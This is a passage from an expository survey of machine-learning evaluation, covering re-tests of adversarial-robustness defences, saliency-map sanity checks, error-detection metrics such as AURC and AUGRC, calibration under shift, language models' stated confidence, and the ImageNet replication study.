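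One of the largest drops in accuracy was for k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest signals in each layer. As a result, small changes to the image make the output jump, and the gradient at any one point is almost meaningless. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image and reduced accuracy to 0.16%, less than adversarial training alone would have achieved.

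Another defence was meant to detect adversarial examples by adding noise and checking whether the model's scores changed unusually. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of them. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their scores resembled those of an ordinary image from a different class, taking the added noise into account, and the defence caught none of them.

Other defences lost less accuracy. One gives each class its own detector for suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to hold up, but its developers had tested it with an attack that tried to fool every wrong class's detector, when fooling one was enough. For the version that adds the detectors to an ordinary classifier, a better attack reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. A second version, which classifies images with the detectors alone, had been tested with a similarly flawed attack, and a better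 one reduced its accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Some problems were simpler. One network used so much randomness that it misclassified the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the image until the network got it wrong. In another case, the developers' attack code left out a standard step of PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks. They thought many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. They chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for all defences. But it shows that a paper could include an adaptive attack, pass peer review at a top conference and still greatly overstate robustness. All but one of the teams behind the defences accepted that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

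### Checklists, standard attacks and RobustBench

Several of the same researchers had already written down how to test a defence properly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise developers to state a precise threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and try as hard as they can to break it. They also advise developers to report accuracy on unaltered images, check that running the attack for more steps doesn't make it stronger, and release their code and trained models. Releasing code and models saves later testers a lot of work, because the team that re-tested the 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

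Carlini and colleagues also warn against averaging over attacks. Suppose one attack succeeds on half the images and a second succeeds on the other half. The model has 50% accuracy against each, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image. The researchers also stress that a useless defence could satisfy the whole checklist.

Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that needed no such judgement. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, including two improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and one attack that uses no gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10%.

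*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard of the same name, which is based on AutoAttack. Its organisers run the attack themselves. They exclude defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for every image, because standard attacks handle these badly. They acknowledge that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard, but prefer reliable scores to a complete list. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, since developers could otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

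In March 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 model had 66.56% robust accuracy. By July 2026 the best score was 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed 98 models with the 8/255 limit. An attacker can therefore still defeat the best defence on about a quarter of these simple photographs, and perhaps more, because an adaptive attack might lower the score again. The newest of the 98 models dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first, so it is unclear which defence leads.

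Results are worse on harder tasks. The average defended model has 32% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 47% on ImageNet, where the perturbation limit is only 4/255.

Bunzel is mainly concerned with how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of such a gap comes from differences in network design, but accuracy was still 7.9 percentage points lower on average for the 41 defences that he could match with an ordinary network of the same design. Papers on defences rarely report this comparison, so a hospital that read one would not learn how many more errors to expect on ordinary inputs.

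### Do real attackers make small changes?

Some researchers doubt that these scores are good evidence of security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would need an imperceptible change and found none. Often a cruder attack would work. For example, the dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' scenario, who wants an insurer to approve unnecessary surgery, could send in a photograph of another patient's melanoma.

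Evidence from working systems mostly supports this criticism. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which attackers used simple tricks against systems with learned components. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to systems with millions of users. They found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt, even when they know the system thoroughly. It therefore helps to lock out anyone who submits several suspicious inputs. A robustness benchmark doesn't measure the benefit of such lockouts, because the attacker can try as often as the test allows.

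Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, complain that reviewers demand near-perfection from defences but accept implausible attacks. They examine a published attack on software that looks for improper access to patient records. In one version, a doctor or nurse has to know of 24,749 accesses, about 30% of a week's total. A typical doctor sees about 20 patients a day and would observe perhaps 140 accesses in a week.

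#### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare costs to decide whether a robust model is worth using. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, and all errors are equally costly. They calculate that a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before counting the extra cost of training it.

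This is generous to robust models, because it assumes they are as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs. The RobustBench figures allow a more realistic estimate. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, R the robust model's accuracy under attack, and z the accuracy it gives up on ordinary inputs. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model pays off when

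k × p × R > (1 − p) × z.

For the leading CIFAR-10 model, R is 0.753 and z is 0.059. If all errors are equally harmful, about 7% of inputs would have to be attacks before the model was worth using. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to 0.08%. The case for robustness therefore depends mostly on how often people attack and how much damage they do, which a benchmark can't measure.

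Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures first, such as requiring users to register, having people check a random sample of predictions, and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. They make an exception for products that attackers can take home and study. Researchers once took apart an antivirus program, found text that it treated as a sign of harmless software, and added that text to malicious files, which the program then let through. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in such cases.

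#### The case for studying small changes

Carlini and colleagues accept that the usual limits on an attacker don't match real threats. But they argue that a model which fails against tiny changes to its input will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, so robustness to tiny changes is necessary but not sufficient. The problem is also precise enough for others to prove a claim wrong, as the re-tests did. A small change is much harder to define for text, which is one reason language models are more difficult to test.

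The argument from necessity works if a realistic attacker can do everything the benchmark attacker can. This is true of someone who uploads an image file. It is less clear for someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign, because a camera may not pick up precise changes to individual pixels.

Carlini and colleagues give a second reason for adversarial testing, which applies even when nobody is attacking the system. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. But a search that changes each pixel of existing photographs by at most 8/255 of its range will not find the problem Uber's car had in Tempe, where a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road.

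### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Explanation methods can also look better than they are. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses nearly the same calculation as PGD. It finds how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score, and displays the result as a picture. People often judge such maps by whether they look sensible. A map that outlines a mole looks sensible, but a program that only traces edges would outline it too.

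*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back towards the image. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's reasoning should change. The second compares maps from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with maps from one trained on the correct labels.

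Plain gradient maps passed, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed when the later layers were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector. A doctor seeing such a map could easily conclude that a skin classifier had relied on the border of a mole, even though the map would have looked much the same for a network that had never been trained on skin images.

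Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, weakened some of these conclusions by arguing that the results depend partly on the pictures. If an image contains one object on an empty background, a good network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object, so their maps will be similar. In experiments on tasks they designed, they found that some of the apparent failures could come from the task rather than the method.

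*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2023) raised two further problems. When only the later layers are random, strong signals from the earlier layers still tend to have a large effect on the output, so a correct map should stay partly the same. A map of meaningless noise can also score very well because it changes completely each time, so a method that passes may still be useless. A clear failure is more informative, but only if the random network uses different parts of the image.

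### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even an accurate saliency map is of little use if people can't tell from it that the network is wrong. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked people to judge whether dog-breed classifiers were fit to use, based on their predictions and saliency maps. Participants mostly failed to spot defective models from the maps and relied instead on whether the predicted labels looked right, which works only for people who already know the correct breed.

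Simpler models don't necessarily solve this. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had participants estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation were better at predicting what a small model would do but worse at noticing a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

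*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased program, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Some also saw maps that often highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have made them suspicious. Their accuracy was only about 2 points higher than with the biased predictions alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

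Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On difficult mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong answers if the explanation let them check the route quickly. A saliency map rarely makes checking easier in this way. A doctor who sees that a program based its answer on the right mole still has to decide whether the mole is malignant.

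## Experiments on whether a model can flag its own errors

People often miss a network's mistakes even when they are shown an explanation, so researchers have also tried using the network's own low confidence scores as a warning. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that many papers on confidence scores begin with nearly the same statement of purpose: networks may fail silently when the data change, so users need a way to detect wrong predictions. The tests in those papers often measured something other than how well the scores detect wrong predictions.

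### Four lines of research

Four research communities work towards this aim, and each has its own way of measuring success.

| Line of research | What its tests measure | Usual test data |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | How well confidence scores separate correct predictions from errors | Images from the training source |
| Out-of-distribution detection | How well scores separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones | Images from the training source, mixed with images of new classes |
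| Selective classification | The error rate on the images the program accepts, and the share it accepts | Images from the training source |
| Uncertainty estimation | How close the predicted probabilities come to the true labels | Mostly images from the training source |

Researchers in misclassification detection usually report a ranking score called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, so 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection use the same formula, but they compare familiar images with unfamiliar ones and ignore whether the model labelled either correctly.

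Uncertainty researchers often use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36, where lower is better. The score can improve because a model is better calibrated or because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, so the score alone doesn't show which of the two a method achieved.

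### Three faults in the tests

Jaeger and colleagues first object that separate tests prevent rival methods from being compared. For example, ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor all train a network to produce an extra confidence score, but they came from three different communities and nobody had compared them.

AUROC also doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. Many of these methods change how the network trains, and so change which images it gets wrong. A method that makes the network less accurate may add errors that are easy to spot, which can raise its AUROC.

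Most tests also covered too narrow a range of failures, using either images from the training source or images of entirely new classes. They left out the changes a clinic would probably meet most often, such as a new camera, a blurred photograph or an unusual form of a known disease. Researchers had already built many benchmarks to measure accuracy under changes like these, but few people had used them to test confidence scores.

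The last fault is that tests of out-of-distribution detection use the wrong label. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a program that tells apes from bears. If it correctly answers "ape" for a species missing from its training data, but the testers count the picture as an outlier, the test rewards a detector for rejecting a correct answer. If the program mistakes an ordinary bear for an ape, the test rewards a detector for accepting the mistake, because the bear is a familiar kind of image.

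Others raised this objection at about the same time. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) warns that a good outlier monitor will reject valid inputs and miss dangerous errors on inputs that resemble the training data. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) points out that the standard test penalises a method for giving low scores to familiar images that the classifier got wrong, even though a user would want those images to score low.

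### One score for making errors and for catching them

Jaeger and colleagues recommended a measure that selective classification researchers had proposed but seldom used. Coverage is the share of predictions a program accepts at a given confidence cut-off, and risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage, and the area under it is called AURC. Lower is better. In the simple form that *SIEVES* (2026) gives, with N predictions,

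AURC = (1/N) × the sum, for k from 1 to N, of the error rate among the k most confident predictions.

Suppose two models each label five images. Model A makes one error, and that prediction ranks fourth by confidence. Model B makes two errors, which rank fourth and fifth.

| Images accepted | Risk for model A | Risk for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
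| 5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| **AURC (average)** | **0.09** | **0.13** |
| **AUROC** | **0.75** | **1.0** |

Model A's error has lower confidence than three of its four correct predictions, so its AUROC is 0.75. Model B's errors are at the bottom of its ranking, so its AUROC is perfect. Anyone who chose by AUROC would pick B, although B makes twice as many errors and is never safer than A at any cut-off. AURC favours A. (Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.07 and 0.09 and the same order.)

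In this example the two models differ only when the clinic accepts all five images. If the clinic sent the two least confident images to a doctor, neither model would cause a silent failure. AURC averages over every cut-off, including many that a particular clinic would never use. *SIEVES* therefore notes that when users know what error rate they can tolerate, the share of cases a model can answer at that rate may matter more than AURC.

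### All the methods on the same test

Jaeger and colleagues then ran methods from all four communities on the same six datasets: animals photographed by automatic cameras in the wild, tissue slides, house numbers, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a set of ImageNet pictures. They used a conventional image network and a newer design, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They trained most combinations five times.

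The tests used images from the training source and images with several kinds of shift. The researchers applied 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths. They also tested on subcategories missing from the training data and on slides from another hospital. For new classes, they used near cases, such as animals held out of training, and far ones, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on objects. In the new-class tests, they removed familiar images that the network misclassified, so that flagging them would not lower a method's score.

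The simplest baseline was the largest softmax output. A variant used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and averaged the softmax outputs of 50 such runs. The published methods included:

- ConfidNet, an add-on that learns to estimate the probability the network gives to the correct label.
- DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier with an option to hold back part of its bet.
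- The largest raw score before softmax.
- Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, taking into account how much the features usually vary.

None of the published methods beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Softmax scores, with or without dropout, were best or close to best on every test except those with new classes. Some methods did well on a single dataset. On familiar tissue slides, for example, ConfidNet's AURC was about half that of plain softmax, 5.0 against 10.1, but on the wild animal dataset it was more than twice that of softmax, 143 against 62. (AURC figures here and below are multiplied by 1,000.)

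ConfidNet's results on CIFAR-100 show the same pattern as the five-image example, but in a real experiment. ConfidNet ranked its errors slightly better than softmax averaged over dropout, with an AUROC of 88.9% against 87.5%. But dropout averaging made the classifier more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%) and had a better AURC (67.0 against 72.7, where lower is better). ConfidNet would therefore look better on AUROC alone, even though it had more silent failures.

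#### Where outlier detectors help

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that outlier methods are the best choice mainly for new classes far from the training data. The results for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 show that such a method can perform worse in other cases.

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
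| Missing subcategories | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes, near (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, far (house numbers) | 456 | 470 |
| New classes, far (TinyImageNet) | 255 | 222 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because every answer to a new-class image is wrong and the number of such images varies between rows. Mahalanobis distance did better than softmax on two of the three sets of new classes, including the near set, but worse on the house numbers, so the distinction between near and far doesn't fully explain the results. For missing subcategories, its AURC was more than double that of softmax. A clinic is likely to see many unusual examples of known diseases, so using Mahalanobis distance instead of softmax could easily do it more harm than good.

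Some researchers divide uncertainty into a part due to noisy data and a part due to gaps in what the model has learned, and expect measures of the second part to work best on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues found no such pattern.

#### A rounding error in the baseline

Earlier comparisons may also have accidentally put the softmax baseline at a disadvantage. Computers usually store a network's outputs as 32-bit numbers. Just below 1, these numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so once the top label's raw score leads the others by about 17, its softmax output rounds to exactly 1. An image with a lead of 18 and one with a lead of 25 then get the same confidence, so it can't be used to tell which prediction is safer.

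Accurate networks often produce leads this large. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the vision transformer's predictions, and the AUROC of its softmax score was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers but 85.9% with 32-bit ones. The choice of precision made almost no difference for the conventional network, which is less confident. If a paper claimed to beat a vision transformer's softmax score by a few points, the gain might therefore have come only from rounding errors in that score. Using more digits or dividing the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax fixes the problem.

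### Does AURC count errors fairly?

Four members of the same group later argued in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) that AURC gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence.

The formula shows why. An error at rank k counts in every average from the k-th onwards, so it adds

(1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N)

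to the AURC. With 1,000 images, an error at the very top adds about 0.0075 and one in the middle adds about 0.0007, so the top error counts nearly 11 times as much. Confident errors are worse, because more cut-offs let them through. But the top error gets past only about twice as many cut-offs as the middle one. The rest of the difference arises because AURC divides by the number of accepted images, which is tiny at the top of the ranking.

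Traub and colleagues proposed dividing by the number of all images instead. Their measure, AUGRC, is the share of all images that end up as silent failures, averaged over the cut-offs. It depends only on accuracy, a, and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

In the five-image example it gives 0.06 for model A and 0.08 for model B, so it also favours A.

The two measures disagree more often on real data. Traub and colleagues repeated the earlier benchmark with 13 confidence scores, and the top three differed between the measures on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, a DeepGamblers score had higher accuracy and better ranking than one based on dropout, yet AURC gave the dropout score the better result. Four confident errors, out of 446 in total, contributed heavily to this result. The images behind these confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly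 measure labelling mistakes.

This is a good reason to prefer AUGRC for comparing methods, but the older notion of risk is still useful. A patient whose image the program has accepted wants to know how often accepted predictions are wrong, and Traub and colleagues agree that risk at a chosen cut-off measures this. Changing the measure also doesn't always change the findings. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), which tests models that combine images and text, reaches the same conclusions with both measures.

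Such areas also favour models that are already accurate, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes about a closely related measure. This is useful to a hospital choosing between two complete systems, because a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to detect, but it makes it harder for a researcher to tell which of two confidence scores is better. The vision transformer, for example, had a far lower AURC than the conventional network on most datasets, but almost entirely because it made fewer errors. Its confidence scores were only about as good as the conventional network's at picking out errors.

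### Calibration under changed conditions

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo and co-authors, drew attention to overconfidence in modern networks. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a constant before softmax. For example, dividing scores of 2 and 0 by 2 changes the softmax outputs from 88% and 12% to 73% and 27%. Developers choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out images.

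With two labels, temperature scaling does not change how images rank by confidence, so it does not help a hospital that only needs to send the least certain tenth of its images to a doctor.

Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping predictions with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. The result, called the expected calibration error, depends somewhat on how many groups they use.

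In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and co-authors found that calibration got worse as images were more heavily corrupted. Jaeger and colleagues' results for the plain softmax score are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, the conventional network's calibration error was 0.03 for ordinary images, 0.16 for corrupted ones and 0.43 when they added the new classes of CIFAR-100. On tissue slides, it rose from 0.01 to 0.14 at an unfamiliar hospital. A hospital that checked calibration only on the developer's images would not have detected this increase.

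Cut-offs also become less reliable when images are corrupted. Jaeger and colleagues used a method that picks a cut-off from held-out images so that, with high probability, at most 15% of accepted predictions are wrong. The method doesn't need calibrated scores, and it worked well on new images from the same source. As corruption increased, however, the error rate among accepted predictions rose above 15%.

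Researchers still mostly study calibration and selective prediction separately. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that calibration studies usually leave out risk and coverage, while selective prediction studies seldom check whether the confidence percentages are accurate. It explains how one can improve while the other gets worse. Averaging several networks removes the confident errors peculiar to one of them, which may lower AURC, but it also pulls confidence towards the middle, which may worsen calibration.

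### Do outlier detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further than Jaeger and colleagues in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that a classifier trained only on familiar classes usually lacks the information needed to recognise unfamiliar ones. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns features that distinguish the two, but it does not need to learn what makes an aeroplane different from both. If an aeroplane shares some of the features that the network uses to identify dogs, the network may classify it as a dog with high confidence.

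Most detectors use either the network's features or its uncertainty. A feature-based detector flags images whose features are far from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped so much that Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Detectors based on uncertainty confuse doubt about an image's label with doubt about whether the image comes from the same source as the training data. A network may assign low confidence to every label for a photograph from that source because it contains several objects, yet may label an unfamiliar image with full confidence. Researchers tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, with cut-offs that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, these cut-offs also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

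They also tested the usual remedies:

- **Training on examples of outliers.** This improved detection on most benchmarks but cut accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes by more than 10%.
- **Adding an "other" class.** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters.
- **Averaging over many plausible networks.** As training data accumulate, the plausible networks come to agree, so their disagreement becomes a weaker signal, even though unfamiliar images are as common as before.
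- **Using larger models.** Bigger networks with more varied training data did better, but slowly. Even a very large one, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, had features that left more than 5% of the error on a hard benchmark beyond the reach of any detector that uses them.

Bishop proposed in 1994 estimating how densely the training data cover each kind of input, but even a correct estimate can be a poor guide to which inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread in a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar ones in a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct density estimate treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious. But if both kinds of input are equally common, −2 is about 400 times more likely to be familiar than unfamiliar, while 2 is about seven times more likely to be unfamiliar. This difference can't be learned from familiar data alone, however much there is, because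 it depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie. A similar limit appears in general form in the theorems on when detection is learnable.

These experiments show that detectors often fail to recognise a shift, but a detector can miss a shift without missing an error. If a network correctly labels a photograph from a new camera, missing the change does no harm. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves say that for mild shifts like this, users may prefer a model that handles the change to one that flags it. Their evidence is most damaging for inputs from new classes, because any label the network gives them is wrong, so a detector that misses the shift also misses an error.

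#### The case for keeping the tasks separate

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) avoids part of the criticism by arguing that, in most applications, "out of distribution" should mean that an image's true label is not among the training labels. The model should not answer for such images. An unfamiliar species of ape would then count as an ape, not an outlier. This definition makes the task coherent, but the task is only one part of catching silent failures because it excludes errors on familiar classes.

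In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose accepting an image only if an outlier score marks it as familiar and its softmax score is high enough. They tested this on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images, and extended AURC to cover pairs of cut-offs, one for each score. For an ImageNet classifier, the best combination reduced this AURC from 98 to 77 when the new classes were far from the training data, but only from 241 to 226 when they were near. Softmax was still a strong choice as a single score.

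Part of this gain is automatic, because their measure uses the test images themselves to pick the best pair of cut-offs at each level of coverage, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. A fairer experiment chose the cut-offs on one set of unfamiliar images and tested them on another. They measured success with F1, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of familiar images that the program both accepts and labels correctly. F1 was 24.4 with softmax alone, 24.9 with the outlier score alone and 26.0 with both. With cut-offs chosen on the test images, the figures were 27.2, 30.3 and 31.9. Using both scores still helped, but its advantage over softmax alone fell from 4.7 points to 1.6 when the outliers differed from those used to choose the cut-offs.

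Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, suggest why many additions to softmax help little. Detectors that measure how clearly an image's features fall into one class repeat information that softmax already contains. A useful second score has to measure changes in the features that don't affect softmax confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the evaluations since 2017 and also reports that elaborate alternatives have rarely beaten the simple scores at detecting errors.

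### Asking language models how sure they are

Many companies that sell large language models don't show users the probabilities the models assign to their outputs. Users can still ask a model to give its confidence in an answer as a percentage, and several recent experiments test how well that percentage predicts whether the answer is correct.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed among the four options and honestly reported 25% confidence would have an average Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse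 than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

The companies have since released stronger models, so the ranking is out of date. The ranking is also a poor guide to calibration alone, because the Brier score also reflects accuracy and how well a model's percentages separate right answers from wrong ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6, which had a low score, the best calibrated, but it was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had reported 82.7% for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall and scored 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its percentages helped show which answers were right.

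A model's stated confidence doesn't help identify its errors on every task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models judge the age of authors. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a high percentage mostly reflected which model had answered.

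Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, set a much harder task. In August, they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate that chance for each. The model then attempted them all. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model settled nine of these, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples.

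| Stated chance of success | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The average estimate was 61.7% but the success rate was only 10.3%, so the estimates were very poorly calibrated. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that an estimate of 50% for every problem would have scored. They were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The success rate was 23.5% on the 17 problems with estimates of at least 75%, compared with 7.1% on the rest.

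With only nine successes, the AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.2. The true uncertainty is larger, because several of the solved problems shared a method of proof and so were not independent. The model also made these forecasts before it began work, so they differ from confidence in a finished answer. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. It gave itself a 90% chance of solving one problem that came down to a set of inequalities it never managed to prove.

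## Experiments with new test sets and changed conditions

A network that can't flag its own errors is less dangerous if it makes few of them when conditions change. To find out whether networks with good test scores stay accurate under such changes, researchers have tested them on newly collected photographs, damaged versions of old ones, and data from other hospitals, cameras and regions.

### A second ImageNet test set

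The mildest change is to collect the same kind of test images again. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the steps that had produced ImageNet's test images. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in about the same years. They then asked paid online workers to pick the photographs that contained a given object from grids of 48. The share of workers who pick a photograph is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy the object is to recognise. For each of 1,000 classes, the researchers chose ten photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

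Networks lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs. The most accurate network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

An obvious suspect was overfitting to the test set, since researchers had tuned their networks on the same images for years. In that case, the newest networks should have gained least on the new photographs. Instead, the results closely followed the line

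new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old images brought slightly more than a point on the new ones, and the ranking of networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that costs every network the same amount.

The choice of photographs mattered much more. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images when the researchers used the photographs with the highest selection frequencies, and 11.8 points lower when they used the matched set. They drew both sets from the same pool and checked the labels in both.

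They also offered a simple model of why the ranking held. Each image has a difficulty and each network has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. If difficulties follow a bell curve, old and new accuracies fall on a straight line once Φ⁻¹ converts them to standard deviations. If the new images lower every network by 0.4 on this scale, a network with 90% accuracy falls to 81% and one with 80% falls to 67%, so the better network stays ahead and loses fewer percentage points.

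In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies. They compared the problem to matching two piles of coins, one of fair coins and one of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and look rigged. Similarly, an unclear photograph may get a high score from ten workers by luck. Flickr's unfiltered photographs probably included more unclear ones than ImageNet did, so more of them got into the new test set.

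When 40 workers judged each photograph again, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop. Most of the drop therefore came from the networks doing worse on slightly less clear pictures. People cope better with such pictures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which human accuracy was similar on both sets.

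### Snow, blur and noise

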